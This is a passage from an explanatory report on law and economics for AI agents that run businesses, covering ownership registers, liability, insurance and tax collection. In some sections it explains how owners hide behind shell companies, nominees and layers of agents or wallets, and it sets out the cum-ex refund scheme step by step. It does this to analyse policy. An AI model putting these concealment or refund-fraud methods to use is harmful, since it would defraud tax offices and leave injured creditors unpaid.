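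Ohio may soon prohibit all of these arrangements. If its pending bill against AI personhood passes, Dana will have to manage the company herself, or form it in another state without knowing whether Ohio's courts will accept its AI manager.

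## Can the person behind an agent be found?

Most of the six views eventually depend on identifying a person. A cheated client can't sue a user she can't identify, a tax form is useless if the signature is false, and an A-corp registry is only as reliable as its list of owners. AI agents are too new to have much of a track record, but companies have long posed the same problem. A company can trade under its own name while its owner stays hidden, and governments have spent more than thirty years trying to identify these owners.

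### The Corporate Transparency Act

The Corporate Transparency Act became law on January 1, 2021, according to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026). It required most small companies to tell the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) who owned or controlled them. Investigators could then look up the owner of a shell company (one with no real business of its own), but the public could not search the database.

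FinCEN's reporting rule took effect in January 2024 and covered about 32 million companies, as Bisanz, Resnikoff and Barganz (2026) explain in *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*. Companies that existed before then had until January 1, 2025 to report.

Business groups argued that Congress had no power over the mere act of forming a company. In March 2024 a federal judge in Alabama agreed, but the order protected only the parties to that case. A Texas judge blocked the Act nationwide on December 3, 2024, four weeks before the deadline, and another Texas judge issued a similar order on January 7, 2025. The Supreme Court suspended the first order later that month, but the second kept the rule on hold until February 18. FinCEN then gave most companies until March 21 to report.

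American companies never had to meet that deadline. On March 2 the Treasury announced that it would not penalize US citizens or domestic companies. On March 26 FinCEN's *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirement Revision and Deadline Extension* (2025), an interim rule, exempted them. The Act lets the Treasury exempt a class of companies if their reports would neither serve the public interest nor be "highly useful" in fighting crime, and if the Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security agree.

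FinCEN reasoned that most small businesses are honest and that their first reports would cost them $21.7 billion, a little under $700 per company. It also noted that banks still have to ask who owns a company when it opens an account. But FinCEN conceded that the exemption could help criminals hide money, and that it had not yet been able to do the analysis needed to value the lost information, so it had no estimate to compare with the $21.7 billion. By then, companies had already borne about 40% of the first year's cost.

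FinCEN's final rule, *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirement Revision* (2026), made the exemption permanent on August 14, 2026. Only companies formed abroad and registered to do business in a US state still have to report, and they don't have to name their American owners.

In its March 2025 notice in the Federal Register, FinCEN expected first reports from about 20,000 foreign companies that had not yet filed, and from another 5,000 new ones each year. The 20,000 is about 0.06% of the original 32 million companies, not 0.6% as the notice states. According to Aschettino's *FinCEN Permanently Frees U.S. Companies and Persons From CTA Beneficial Ownership Reporting*, FinCEN had raised its estimate by the final rule to about 28,000 foreign companies in all, of which 13,000 had filed. On either estimate, more than 99.9% of the companies originally covered no longer have to report.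 As commenters on the rule warned, a foreigner who would rather not report can now form an American company instead.

The Act itself has survived in court. In December 2025 the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit reversed the Alabama ruling. It held that the Act regulates companies' economic activity, including "the level of secrecy with which they do business," and does not on its face violate the ban on unreasonable searches and seizures (quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Corporate Transparency Act Block Lifted After Trump Rule Shakeup*, 2025). The National Small Business Association then asked the Supreme Court to strike the Act down so that no later administration could revive the duty for American companies (Law360, *Corp. Transparency Law Unconstitutional, Justices Told*). The justices declined that case and a similar one in October 2026 (MLex, *Corporate Transparency Act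 cases declined by US Supreme Court*, 2026). For now, Congress may require companies to name their owners, but the Treasury has chosen not to require this of American companies.

A later administration could require ownership reports again, but it might have to collect them from scratch, because FinCEN plans to delete what American companies and citizens have already reported. It plans to do this in a single sweep of its database, using documents such as passports and driver's licenses to work out who is American. davidlopezkurtz, in *Shall Be Maintained*, quotes a clause of the Act that requires FinCEN to keep ownership information for at least five years after a company ends. FinCEN seems to think the clause does not cover reports that companies no longer have to make.

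On October 27, 2026, twenty states and the District of Columbia, led by Oregon and Illinois, sued to overturn the exemption and stop the deletion. In their complaint, they call the rules an effective repeal and say they expect FinCEN to finish the deletion by February 2027, according to The Dispute Index's *21 states sue over Treasury rule ending U.S. company ownership reports* (2026). According to Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* (2026), it is unclear whether the deletion has begun. If FinCEN finishes before the court rules, the database could be empty even if the states win.

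West Virginia led 26 states in supporting a challenge to the Act, according to its Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General McCuskey leads multistate coalition to protect small businesses*). New York enacted the first state disclosure law for LLCs, but Pillsbury (2026) reports that it took effect with a narrower scope than lawmakers had intended.

### Who may look in Europe's registers

European countries still collect the names of companies' beneficial owners in registers, but who may see them is disputed. EU law used to open these registers to everyone. In 2022, in a case about Luxembourg's register, the EU's Court of Justice struck down that rule because it interfered too much with privacy and the protection of personal data.

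The court returned to the subject on May 21, 2026, after several Italian firms objected to revealing their clients. The firms manage assets in their own names, but the clients remain the owners, so the firms argued that the arrangement was not a trust. Courthouse News' *EU court backs Italy push to unmask fiduciary trusts* reports that the judges looked instead at its "veil effect," meaning that the firm's name can hide the owner's, regardless of who holds formal title.

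The court also approved access to the registers for anyone with a "legitimate interest" (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Anti-money laundering*, 2026). Kanstinger's *ECJ* (2026) explains that this access survived when open access had not because applicants have to show an interest in fighting money laundering, terrorist financing or the crimes behind them, and owners can ask for an exemption if disclosure would put them at serious and disproportionate risk. If officials refuse the exemption, a court must be able to protect the owner while it reviews the refusal.

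A pending case, C-609/26, will determine how easily owners in Luxembourg can get such an exemption. According to MLex's *Limits on access to beneficial ownership data face EU top court review* (2026), the Court of Justice must decide whether owners have to show a risk to them personally and whether national security can justify restricting access. If a general risk is enough, wealthy owners might be able to block most requests.

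Neither the European nor the American system does much for an ordinary creditor. Dana's client wants compensation for a bad translation, which does not count as an interest in fighting money laundering, and FinCEN's database was closed to private litigants even when it covered nearly every company. Investigators can use both systems, and journalists and campaigners can also use the European one. A register of AI agents would have to give injured customers their own right of access, as the license-plate design does. A register open to everyone would probably fail in Europe for the same reason the open company registers did.

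### Thousands of emails asking for an anonymous company

A register also needs someone to check that the owners' names are true. For companies, that job often falls to formation firms, which set up companies and sell them. One such firm advertised a corporation as "a fall guy, a servant, a good friend or a decoy."

*Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment on company formation firms that Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman ran in 2010–11 and again in 2020–21. For the first round, the researchers searched Google for formation firms in every country and found 3,773, of which 1,785 were American. They then emailed the firms, posing as 21 fictitious consultants from regions including northern Europe and West Africa. The emails said the consultants wanted a company to limit their liability, reduce their taxes and keep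 their affairs confidential, and asked what it would cost and which identity documents they had to send. Each firm received two emails, at least three months apart.

International rules require these firms to identify a company's real owner. The researchers counted a reply as compliant if the firm required a certified copy of a government photo ID, partly compliant if it accepted an ordinary copy, and non-compliant if it offered a company without any ID.

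| Result, as a share of emails | 2010–11 | 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | 60.5% | 61.9% |
| Refused the business | 10.5% | 14.5% |
| Asked for certified ID | 9.7% | 5.6% |
| Asked for ordinary ID | 10.2% | 9.1% |
| Asked for no ID | 8.7% | 10.0% |

In the first round, 616 of 7,146 emails produced an offer with no ID required, or 22% of the replies. The researchers estimated that a customer would have to contact about 11 firms worldwide, on average, to get an untraceable company. The number was about 10 in the rich countries of the OECD and 12 in developing countries, but more than 25 in the offshore centers that rich countries often blame. American firms rarely replied, but more than 40% of those that did asked for no ID.

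In *Anonymous shell companies*, Allred, Findley and colleagues also varied the emails at random to see what would make firms more careful. Some customers came from places that should have looked riskier, and some emails mentioned international law or the threat of penalties. Firms hardly distinguished between risky customers and safe ones.

Many countries tightened their rules between the two rounds, but the second round, of about 5,400 emails, shows no improvement. The small decline may not mean much, because the researchers searched more thoroughly the second time and so tested a different set of firms. Also, some firms that offered a company by email might have asked for a passport before completing the sale.

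The offshore results are a reason not to give up on such rules. Offshore jurisdictions were under the most pressure from the FATF and the United States, and their firms were the most careful. In 2010, countries with stricter laws on paper tended to have more careful firms, though the laws accounted for only about 17% of the variation between countries.

Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu would leave the registration of AI agents to third-party registries. If those registries compete for customers and earn a fee for each agent, they will have the same reason as the formation firms not to ask too many questions. A government that accredits registries would have to test them, and could do so cheaply with fake applications like Findley's.

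### Britain's unchecked names

Britain let companies declare their own controllers without asking for proof. Findley and colleagues found a controller named Mr Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven," and another named Mr XXXXXX. These entries are embarrassing but fairly harmless, since nobody would believe them. A plausible false name does more damage because an investigator may spend months on it.

In November 2025 the UK began requiring company directors and controllers to verify their identities, which should get rid of invented people. But an identity check shows only that a person exists, not that they control the company, so a nominee can pass it with a genuine passport.

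### Hiding with the help of AI agents

People hide behind companies by paying nominees, owning one company through another, entering false details that nobody checks, or keeping every stake below the reporting threshold. In the United States, most of them no longer need these methods, because the government has stopped requiring their companies to report who owns them.

An AI agent can find a careless intermediary with almost no effort, because it can contact 2,500 firms where a person would find contacting 25 a nuisance. Raising average standards among formation firms or registries would therefore do little to stop a determined owner, who needs only one that asks no questions. Regulators would have to find the worst ones and shut them down.

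Agents also make layering much cheaper. A shell company costs from a few hundred to a few thousand dollars, even if an agent fills in the paperwork. But an owner can put a dozen agents and wallets between herself and a sale for almost nothing, and no law requires anyone to record the links. Thresholds become easier to avoid too, because splitting an agent's income takes only more wallets, whereas keeping a shareholding below 25% takes at least four other shareholders, real or invented.

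False documents get cheaper wherever a registry accepts scans and video calls, which is why Knobel wants identity checks done in person. These checks would push fraudsters toward nominees, whom AI agents can recruit but can't replace. A nominee still has to be a real person willing to take the risk, and won't charge less for it just because software does the recruiting. In-person checks are therefore worth having even though nominees can pass them, at least for agents that handle enough money to justify the expense.

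AI agents could weaken one argument for abolishing company registers, which is that reporting takes owners too much time. FinCEN estimated that a company with a simple ownership structure needed 90 minutes to report, and software could do much of that work. But a register of AI agents would face the same political problem as the company register, because millions of honest owners would notice the forms and few people would hear about the frauds that investigators solved with them.

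### Agents with no owner

A better register would not help if an agent had no owner to record. Frank Fagan, a law professor, discusses this case in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, starting from a 2023 Bloomberg column by the economist Tyler Cowen. Cowen observed that an AI agent can create other agents without being told to. He suggested that nobody owns these new agents, because the first agent's owner never asked for them. They could still earn money, pay for servers and invest in new abilities, and nobody would owe tax on their income.

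Cowen feared that people would renounce their agents to escape tax. Untaxed agents could also undercut human workers and agents whose owners pay tax. In Fagan's example, a tax-filing service with a hidden owner could charge less than its honest competitors until it drove them out.

Fagan argues that property law can supply an owner. If someone can trace the new agent to its source, the doctrine of accession gives it to the source's owner, much as the owner of a cow owns its calf. If Dana's agent created another agent, Dana would own it, even if it appeared years later and she knew nothing about it.

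If nobody can trace an agent, Fagan would assign ownership based on where it runs. An agent on a server that one person or company uses exclusively would belong to that person or company. In a shared data center, it would belong to the first person to decrypt it and take control, a rule that Roman law applied to ownerless things. If capturing an agent would cost more than the agent is worth, a government or charity could offer a bounty.

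Accession seems a good answer to Cowen's original case, since it makes sense to tax the owner of the parent agent on what its offspring earn. First possession is harder to defend. An outsider can't easily tell an abandoned agent from one whose owner values privacy, so the rule could reward theft. The person who released the agent probably also has the key, and could wait until the agent had run up debts and unpaid taxes, then "capture" it and claim to be its innocent new owner.

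Lawmakers could prevent that by making whoever captures an agent responsible for its old debts. But then nobody would want an agent that owed $300,000 and held $70,000 unless the bounty covered the difference. The public would then be paying the agent's creditors. The rule about servers could also make someone the owner of an agent that had broken into their computer.

Shruti Rajagopalan applies liability law to the same case in a 2026 article, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI*. Rajagopalan distinguishes agents that one firm builds and deploys, agents whose developer and deployer are separate but known, and agents for which nobody can identify either. Agency law, product liability, enterprise liability, negligence and strict liability all fail for the last group, each at a different point but always because there is no responsible person to reach.

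Rajagopalan does not think legal personhood would make an ownerless agent answerable, because the agent has no human officeholders. Even the rivers and Hindu idols that count as legal persons have acted through people a court could question, prosecute or replace. Rajagopalan would instead borrow six requirements from the rules for aircraft, ships, drones, driverless cars and trucking companies: registration, identification, verification, financial responsibility, traceability over the agent's whole life, and a way to suspend it.

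Most of these measures have to be in place before an agent loses its owner. They would prevent many ownerless agents but would not help find an owner for one that somebody had released without registering it. Only suspension would still work, and it would depend on the companies that sell the agent computing power or handle its payments.

Ownerless agents are hard to count because, on a blockchain, a wallet without an owner looks the same as a wallet with a hidden one. Fagan does not yet consider lost ownership a significant problem, because owners typically identify themselves and take the profits. The closest court case, *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, involved no AI. In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that the Treasury could not sanction certain programs behind the Tornado Cash mixer as property, because nobody could own, control or change them. Software like that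 would also defeat Fagan's rule, since nobody can take possession of a program that nobody can control. Most AI agents are easier to deal with because they run on rented computers, which the provider can switch off.

### Finding Dana and the agent hers hired

Dana isn't hiding, so the client would probably find her. She pays a hosting company, and if she has ever turned the agent's stablecoins into dollars, a crypto exchange probably has a copy of her ID. A court could order either company to name her. If she had run the business through an Ohio LLC, FinCEN's database would not have helped, because American companies no longer have to report their owners and the client could not have searched it.

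Dana knows less about the agent that hers hired, because she has only its wallet address. If its operator sells the proceeds through an exchange that checks its customers' identities, she could find that person the same way. If the operator used a shell company from a firm that asked for no ID, she probably couldn't trace them any further. If the agent had no owner, Fagan's rule would let Dana capture it and keep whatever was in its wallet, provided she could break the encryption.

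## Can that person be made to pay?

If Dana's client finds her, sues and wins, the court will order her to pay $300,000, but the client still has to collect it. If Dana had put the agent in a company that held $20,000, the client might get only $20,000. Owners who know they can lose only a little have less reason to prevent a large loss, so a shortage of assets makes accidents more likely and also leaves victims unpaid.

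### The judgment-proof problem

In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) models an owner who can spend x on care to reduce the probability p(x) of an accident that causes a loss L. The best level of care for everyone together minimizes x + p(x)L, the cost of care plus the expected harm. But if the owner is strictly liable and has assets y that are smaller than L, they can lose at most y. An owner who cares only about average results will therefore minimize x + p(x)y and take too little care. Below some level of assets, the owner will take none.

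Suppose Dana's company starts the year with $20,000, and there is a 2% chance that its agent will make a $300,000 mistake. The expected harm is $6,000. For $1,000, the company could remove the risk by having a lawyer check every legal translation, so the check is worth buying. But the company can lose only $20,000, so its expected liability is 2% of that, or $400. If Dana thinks only of the company's money, she won't pay $1,000 to avoid an expected loss of $400.

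The check starts to pay for itself once the company holds $50,000, because 2% of $50,000 is $1,000. With $70,000 in the wallet at the end of the year, Dana would have a reason to buy the check. She would never have one if she moved the profits into her own account every month.

Owners with little money also take on work they should turn down. Suppose legal translation earns the company $700 a year before the cost of any accidents. Doing it safely costs $1,000, and doing it without the check costs clients $6,000 on average, so the company should give it up. But the company expects to pay only $400 if it skips the check, so it keeps doing the work.

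The problem is milder when liability depends on fault. Suppose the lawyer's check only halves the risk, from 2% to 1%. It still prevents $3,000 of expected harm for $1,000. Under strict liability, the check saves the company 1% of its assets on average, so the company needs $100,000 in assets before it will pay for the check. Under a negligence rule, a company that had made the check would owe nothing even if a mistake got through, so the check saves 2% of its assets and $50,000 is enough. But a careful company's clients get no compensation.

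Few such owners will buy insurance voluntarily. A fair premium for $300,000 of cover would be $6,000, and $5,600 of that would go toward losses the company could not have paid itself.

### Capital, insurance and owners' liability

Lawmakers can raise the amount at stake by requiring companies to hold minimum capital or insurance, or by making owners liable too. The table assumes that the lawyer's check costs $1,000 and removes the whole risk, and that insurers charge only the expected loss.

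| Rule | Expected cost of skipping the check | Does Dana buy it? | Most the client could collect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, and the company holds $20,000 | $400 | No | $20,000 |
| Minimum capital of $60,000 | $1,200 | Yes | $60,000 |
| Compulsory $300,000 policy, and the insurer can verify the check | $6,000 | Yes | $300,000 |
| Compulsory $300,000 policy, and the insurer cannot verify it | $0 | No | $300,000 |
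| Dana is liable too and owns $200,000 | $4,400 | Yes | $220,000 |

A minimum capital requirement of $60,000 is enough to make Dana careful, but it would leave the client far short if something still went wrong. A requirement of $300,000 would cover the client but shut out most people like Dana, including those who could easily pay for the $6,000 of harm they cause on average. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, identifies this exclusion as the main drawback of such rules. A company can also meet the requirement and then borrow against its assets, and a lender with a mortgage or similar security usually gets paid before an injured client does.

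Compulsory insurance protects the client best, but its effect on care depends on whether the insurer can confirm that a lawyer checks the work. If it can, it can drop the premium from $6,000 to nothing, and Dana will pay $1,000 for the check. If it can't, the premium is $6,000 either way and the insurer bears the loss, so she has no reason to buy the check. A company with $70,000 of its own at risk would have bought it, so insurance makes Dana less careful when the insurer can't confirm the check.

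Shavell's example is a nuclear plant, where an insurer can easily see whether the operator has installed a safety device but not how well it trains its staff. With an AI agent, an insurer can likewise verify a spending cap written into a wallet's code, or a log showing that a human approved each job. It will find it much harder to judge how sensibly Dana words her instructions, or how an update to the underlying model has changed the agent's error rate.

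According to Shavell, extending liability to another person helps if that person has assets and can control the one who causes the harm. Dana qualifies if she owns a house, but if she is a student with an overdraft, making her personally liable changes almost nothing. The agent's developer probably meets both conditions better than she does, which is a practical argument for Kolt's proposal to put more of the loss on developers. Shavell also considers criminal penalties, since prison can deter people who have no money, but an honest operator whose software makes a mistake has committed no crime.

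### What insurers will cover

A duty to insure is useful only if insurers sell the coverage. Until recently, most business policies did not mention AI, which left policyholders to argue that AI claims were covered. Insurers have started to exclude those claims explicitly. Since January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard wording for much of the American insurance industry, has offered optional clauses that let insurers exclude generative AI claims from general liability policies. W. R. Berkley, a large commercial insurer, has drafted a much broader exclusion for professional and directors' liability.

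The second kind of exclusion would hurt Dana more. General liability insurance mostly covers injuries and damaged property, but her client lost money. She would need professional liability insurance to cover that, as a human translator would.

Specialist insurers are entering the market as others leave it. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began selling policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for businesses whose customers sue over an AI tool that performed worse than expected. Such a policy suits a chatbot that deteriorates, but it may not suit Dana, because an agent that has always made one serious mistake a year is performing as expected. Another new firm, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, has agents audited against its own standard before it insures them. This is the kind of inspection that Shavell's analysis calls for, though the market is too new for anyone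 to know whether the audits predict losses.

### When owners lose limited liability

Limited liability lets people invest in a business without watching everything its managers do, and it may prevent the client from collecting more than $20,000. Courts sometimes disregard the company and make its owners pay, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil.

Ohio's Supreme Court set its test in 1993 and tightened it in 2008. The owner must have controlled the company so completely that it had no mind, will or existence of its own. The owner must also have used that control to commit fraud, an illegal act or something similarly unlawful, and the plaintiff must have suffered a loss as a result. As the only owner, Dana would seem to meet the first condition, though she could argue that an AI agent she never supervised made the company's decisions. No court seems to have ruled on that argument.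 The client would fail on the second condition anyway, because a bad translation is not fraud.

Courts rarely make an owner pay a company's debts just because the company has too little money. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a New York taxi had run over a pedestrian. Carlton had split his fleet among ten companies, each with two cabs and the $10,000 of insurance that the law then required. New York's highest court held that this arrangement alone did not make him personally liable. Someone with many AI agents could do the same by putting each in its own company with the least insurance the law allowed. A low insurance requirement can therefore do harm, because the owner can point to having met it.

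The client has two better ways to reach Dana's own property. Limited liability does not protect an owner from claims over her own wrongs, so Dana would have to pay if she had been careless herself, for instance by letting an untested agent handle contracts. And if she emptied the company after hearing about the error, fraudulent transfer law would let the client recover what she took.

### Blockchain organizations in court

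Limited liability protects people who form a company. Courts have had to decide what happens when people run a business through software without forming one. The main cases involve DAOs, blockchain organizations that some states now recognize in their company laws.

The first defendant was Ooki DAO. According to Hunton's *CFTC Wins Default Judgment Against Ooki DAO*, a company called bZeroX ran a crypto trading program from 2019 to 2021 and then handed control to the DAO. In September 2022 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American derivatives markets, sued the DAO for running an illegal trading platform. The CFTC could not find anyone to accept the lawsuit. Kramer Levin's *Ooki DAO Default Judgment* reports that the court let the regulator post the papers in the help chat box and discussion forum on the DAO's website. The court treated the DAO as an unincorporated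 association, a group that acts together without forming a legal entity.

Nobody appeared in court to defend Ooki DAO. A lawyer quoted by Blockworks explained that anyone who did might have been admitting to membership, and therefore to personal liability. In June 2023 the Northern District of California entered a default judgment for $643,542 in *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Ooki DAO* (2023). The CFTC (2023) called it a "sweeping victory." The order also bars the DAO from trading and applies to any company that hosts its website or registers its domain name.

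The CFTC does not appear to have reported collecting any of the $643,542. It had more success with people it could name. bZeroX and its two founders settled and agreed to pay $250,000 on the day the CFTC sued the DAO.

Private plaintiffs have tried to make DAO members pay directly. Users who lost crypto in a phishing attack sued the same organization under its earlier name, bZx DAO. In March 2023 a federal judge in San Diego ruled that holders of its voting tokens could be partners in a general partnership, as Proskauer's *DAO Deemed General Partnership in Negligence Suit over Crypto Hack* reports. General partners are personally liable for the partnership's debts.

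In *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2024), the Northern District of California applied the theory to wealthy investors. Lido pools its users' cryptocurrency, earns rewards with it and keeps a share, which the judge estimated at $50 million a year. Andrew Samuels bought about 132 of its tokens on an exchange in 2023, sold them at a loss and sued on behalf of everyone who had bought Lido's tokens since December 2022. He alleged that Lido should have registered them as securities. One of Lido's founders lives in Cyprus and another on a remote Australian territory, and nobody seems to know where the third is. So Samuels also sued four investment firms, including Andreessen Horowitz, which had paid $70 million for tokens.

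In *Appoint Entity to Respond to Pending Class Action Litigation Against Lido DAO*, token holders considered paying a company named Dolphin about $200,000 in the stablecoin DAI to seek a dismissal. Dolphin then told the court that Lido was autonomous software that nobody managed, so there was nothing to sue. Judge Vince Chhabria rejected this argument. According to the complaint, Lido held votes, kept a treasury and had hired more than 70 people. He called these "the actions of an entity run by people" and remarked that the investors did not have "the audacity" to make the same argument.

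Under California law, two or more people who carry on a business for profit as co-owners form a partnership whether or not they mean to. The partners are jointly and severally liable, as Patton Sullivan Brodehl's *The "DAO Jungle" Chronicles* explains, so a plaintiff can collect the full amount from any partner who has the money. Chhabria let the case go ahead against Lido and three of the investors, who had allegedly helped run Lido or planned to. He dismissed the claims against the fourth investor, Robot Ventures, because the plaintiff had alleged too little about what the firm had done.

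That was a ruling on the complaint, whose allegations the judge had to assume were true. *Key Crypto Class Action Trends And Rulings In 2025* (Donoho, 2025) reports that in September 2025 the court found that any right to arbitrate had been lost after so many months of litigation. No court appears to have awarded damages against Lido or its investors.

If Dana and a friend ran her agent together and split the profits without forming a company, the same rule would probably make each of them liable for the whole $300,000. A developer that took a share of the profits and helped run the business might face the same claim. But the rule applies only when at least two people are in business together, so it can't be used when an agent has no owner. It also gives investors a reason to stay passive, as the dismissal of the claims against Robot Ventures shows, which leaves fewer solvent people watching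 the business.

Dolphin's argument may come up again in a stronger form. Chhabria rejected it because people were visibly running Lido, but an AI agent that makes its own decisions and has no staff or voters would fit Dolphin's description much better.

### Terms that leave the loss with the user

The companies that supply wallets and agents usually have more money than their users, and they write contracts to protect it. In late 2024 Coinbase, a large crypto exchange, released AgentKit, free, open-source software that lets an AI agent hold and use a crypto wallet. Its license, the standard Apache 2.0, provides the code "as is" and without warranties. Users assume the risk, and contributors owe no damages unless the law requires it or they have agreed otherwise in writing. The license was not written for AI agents, but its terms are broad enough to leave a user with the cost of almost anything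 an agent does with the wallet. Paid services usually have their own terms, which often include the damages caps and arbitration clauses that Dana would face if she sued her agent's developer.

Contracts like these bind the people who accept them. Dana's client never agreed to her wallet provider's terms, so they neither block a claim by the client nor create one. The client has a claim only if the provider owed the client some duty of its own, and American courts seldom make a business pay for a stranger's purely financial loss.

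Companies that aren't party to a user agreement can't easily use its protection either. In the Ninth Circuit's *Houghton v. Polychain Alchemy, LLC* (2025), buyers of tokens issued by Compound DAO sued its investors. One investor, an Andreessen Horowitz company, asked for arbitration because the lead plaintiff had bought her tokens on Coinbase, whose user agreement requires it. The court refused because the agreement covered disputes between "you and Coinbase," and the claim rested on securities law rather than on any promise in the agreement. The company had also litigated for 20 months before asking. The ruling is unpublished and sets no precedent, but it suggests that a developer or investor who wants protection from an agent's users will need a contract with them.

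### Refunds of tax nobody had paid

Withholding spares tax offices many of these difficulties, but only if they check refund claims carefully. In the cum-ex trades, banks and traders obtained multiple refunds of dividend tax that had been withheld only once, or not at all.

The German version worked roughly as follows, with the tax rounded to 25%:

1. A pension fund owns shares that are about to pay a €1 million dividend. Just before the payment, a trader who owns no shares sells the same number to a buyer, with the dividend included.
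2. The company pays the dividend. It sends €250,000 to the tax office, and the fund receives €750,000 and a certificate for the tax.
3. The trader now gets the fund's shares, which are worth about €1 million less without the dividend, and delivers them to the buyer. The trader adds €750,000 to replace the dividend the buyer was promised.
4. The buyer's bank treats the €750,000 as a dividend after tax and issues a second certificate for €250,000.
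5. The fund and the buyer each use a certificate to claim a refund or credit. The tax office has received €250,000 and gives up €500,000.

The buyer breaks even and the trader gains €250,000, which the participants divide among themselves. The scheme worked because the bank issuing the second certificate had not withheld any tax and could not tell whether anyone else had. Since 2012, Germany has required the bank that pays the dividend into the investor's account to both deduct the tax and certify the deduction.

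Germany lost an estimated €10 billion to cum-ex trades and has recovered only part of it. In 2021 its Federal Court of Justice ruled that the trades were criminal tax evasion and upheld an order taking about €176 million from the bank M.M. Warburg.

Denmark's tax agency says it paid about 12.7 billion kroner, close to $2 billion, on false claims between 2012 and 2015. Many of the claims came from small foreign pension plans that a treaty exempted from Danish dividend tax. The plans sent papers showing shares and dividends, and the agency paid without establishing that the plans had ever owned the shares. In December 2024 a Danish court sentenced the trader Sanjay Shah to 12 years in prison.

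A system of withholding on AI agents' earnings would have the same weak point wherever it gave credit based on a document alone. Owners can have their agents trade with each other at almost no cost, as the circular x402 payments in Ling and colleagues' count suggest. If each payment produced a certificate of tax withheld, a fraudster could generate thousands of certificates. The safest rule is to grant a credit only when the tax office can match it to money it has received, and to allow only the business that made a deduction to certify it. Matching takes time, so honest owners like Dana would wait longer for their refunds.

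### Collecting across a border

Many of Dana's clients live abroad. If one of them won a judgment at home, an Ohio court would probably enforce it, because most American states recognize foreign judgments for money if the foreign court was fair and had jurisdiction over the defendant. An American client with a judgment against an operator overseas depends on the law of the operator's country. A 2019 Hague convention on enforcing judgments covers the European Union, Britain and others. The United States has signed it but is not bound by it.

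Arbitration awards are easier to enforce abroad than court judgments, because more than 170 countries have agreed to enforce them under the 1958 New York Convention. The arbitration clauses that users dislike in providers' terms could therefore help someone who traded with a foreign agent, if the agent's operator had accepted one.

Tax offices have more trouble collecting abroad than clients do. Courts traditionally refuse to collect another country's taxes, and the Hague convention excludes tax. Only a handful of countries have treaties with the United States that provide for general help with tax collection, so the IRS would struggle to collect from an operator in most of the world. Denmark's tax agency got around the courts' usual refusal in Britain, where the Supreme Court held in 2023 that it was trying to recover money lost to fraud, not to collect tax. A New York jury found for the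 agency in February 2025 in a case worth about $500 million, but that October the High Court in London dismissed its £1.4 billion claim, finding that the agency had hardly checked the refund applications.

Money in a crypto wallet can be easier to reach than money in a foreign bank account. Circle and Tether, which issue the two largest dollar stablecoins, can freeze tokens at a particular address, and they have done so for courts and police. If the agent that Dana's agent hired still held her $5,000 in one of those coins, she could ask a court to order a freeze without knowing who the operator was. She would need the freeze before the agent spent the money or exchanged it for bitcoin, which no company can freeze.

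## Who should bear a loss that nobody intended?

Suppose Dana's client has found her and she can pay. It still isn't obvious that she should, since nobody intended the $300,000 loss. But unless the law shifts the loss to someone else, the client bears it.

People have proposed four answers. Strict attribution to the user makes Dana pay however careful she was. UNCITRAL's rule that an unexpected outcome is no reason to deny attribution tends to support this. A fault rule makes whoever was careless pay, and leaves the loss with the client if everyone took reasonable care. Others would hold the developer liable, drawing on Lee's point that developers keep influencing an agent in ways its user can't see. Kolt would divide the loss according to who could have prevented it.

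### Who can prevent the loss most cheaply

Economists often argue that a loss should fall on whoever could have avoided it at the lowest cost. In the example of Dana's company, a 2% yearly chance of a $300,000 error gives an expected loss of $6,000. Suppose now that no lawyer's check is available. The developer can cut the chance to 0.5% by testing the agent on legal texts, at a cost of $500 per customer. Dana can get the same result by paying a second translator $3,000 to reread the work. Once one of them has acted, the other's step would not reduce the chance any further.

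At 0.5% the expected loss is $1,500, so the cut lowers it by $4,500. Either step is worth taking, but the developer's costs $2,500 less. The table shows who would act under each rule if everyone knew the odds, had enough money to pay and made no side deals.

| Rule | Who takes the step | Who bears the remaining $1,500 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| User always liable | Dana, for $3,000 | Dana | $4,500 |
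| User liable only if careless | Dana, for $3,000 | The client | $4,500 |
| Developer always liable | The developer, for $500 | The developer | $2,000 |
| Developer liable only if careless | The developer, for $500 | The client | $2,000 |
| Each liable for half | The developer, for $500 | Dana and the developer | $2,000 |

An equal split works because the step saves each of them $2,250, half of $4,500, which is enough to persuade the developer but not Dana. Any split that gives the developer more than a third of the liability has the same effect. If the developer's share is below a ninth, only Dana has a reason to act. Between a ninth and a third, the step would save either of them more than it costs, so each may wait for the other.

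In *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, Gabison and Xian (2025) note that users may be unable to spot an agent's defects or fix the ones they find. That favors making the provider liable. But providers can't predict how customers will use an agent, so they resist open-ended liability. Gabison and Xian draw on the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that parties can bargain their way to a sensible allocation of liability once the law makes clear who is liable by default.

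In the example, if the law puts the loss on Dana, she gains by paying the developer anything less than $3,000 to do the testing, and the developer gains from anything above $500. At a price of $1,000, Dana saves $2,000 and the developer makes $500. The developer, who can test more cheaply, does the testing even though Dana is liable.

Such a bargain can fail for several ordinary reasons. Dana can't see whether the developer has done the tests, and she has little reason to pay for a promise she can't check. If she thinks errors happen once in a thousand years, she will put her expected loss at $300 and refuse to pay even $500. A company with only $20,000 would refuse too, because the step saves it just 1.5% of that, or $300. Most users also accept standard terms with a click, and hiring a lawyer to negotiate better ones would soon use up the $2,500 at stake.

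Businesses that buy agents in bulk can negotiate better terms. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit expects them to demand that vendors cover losses from unauthorized acts, and it expects vendors to ask for damages caps and insist that a human supervise the agent. These terms bind only the companies that sign them.

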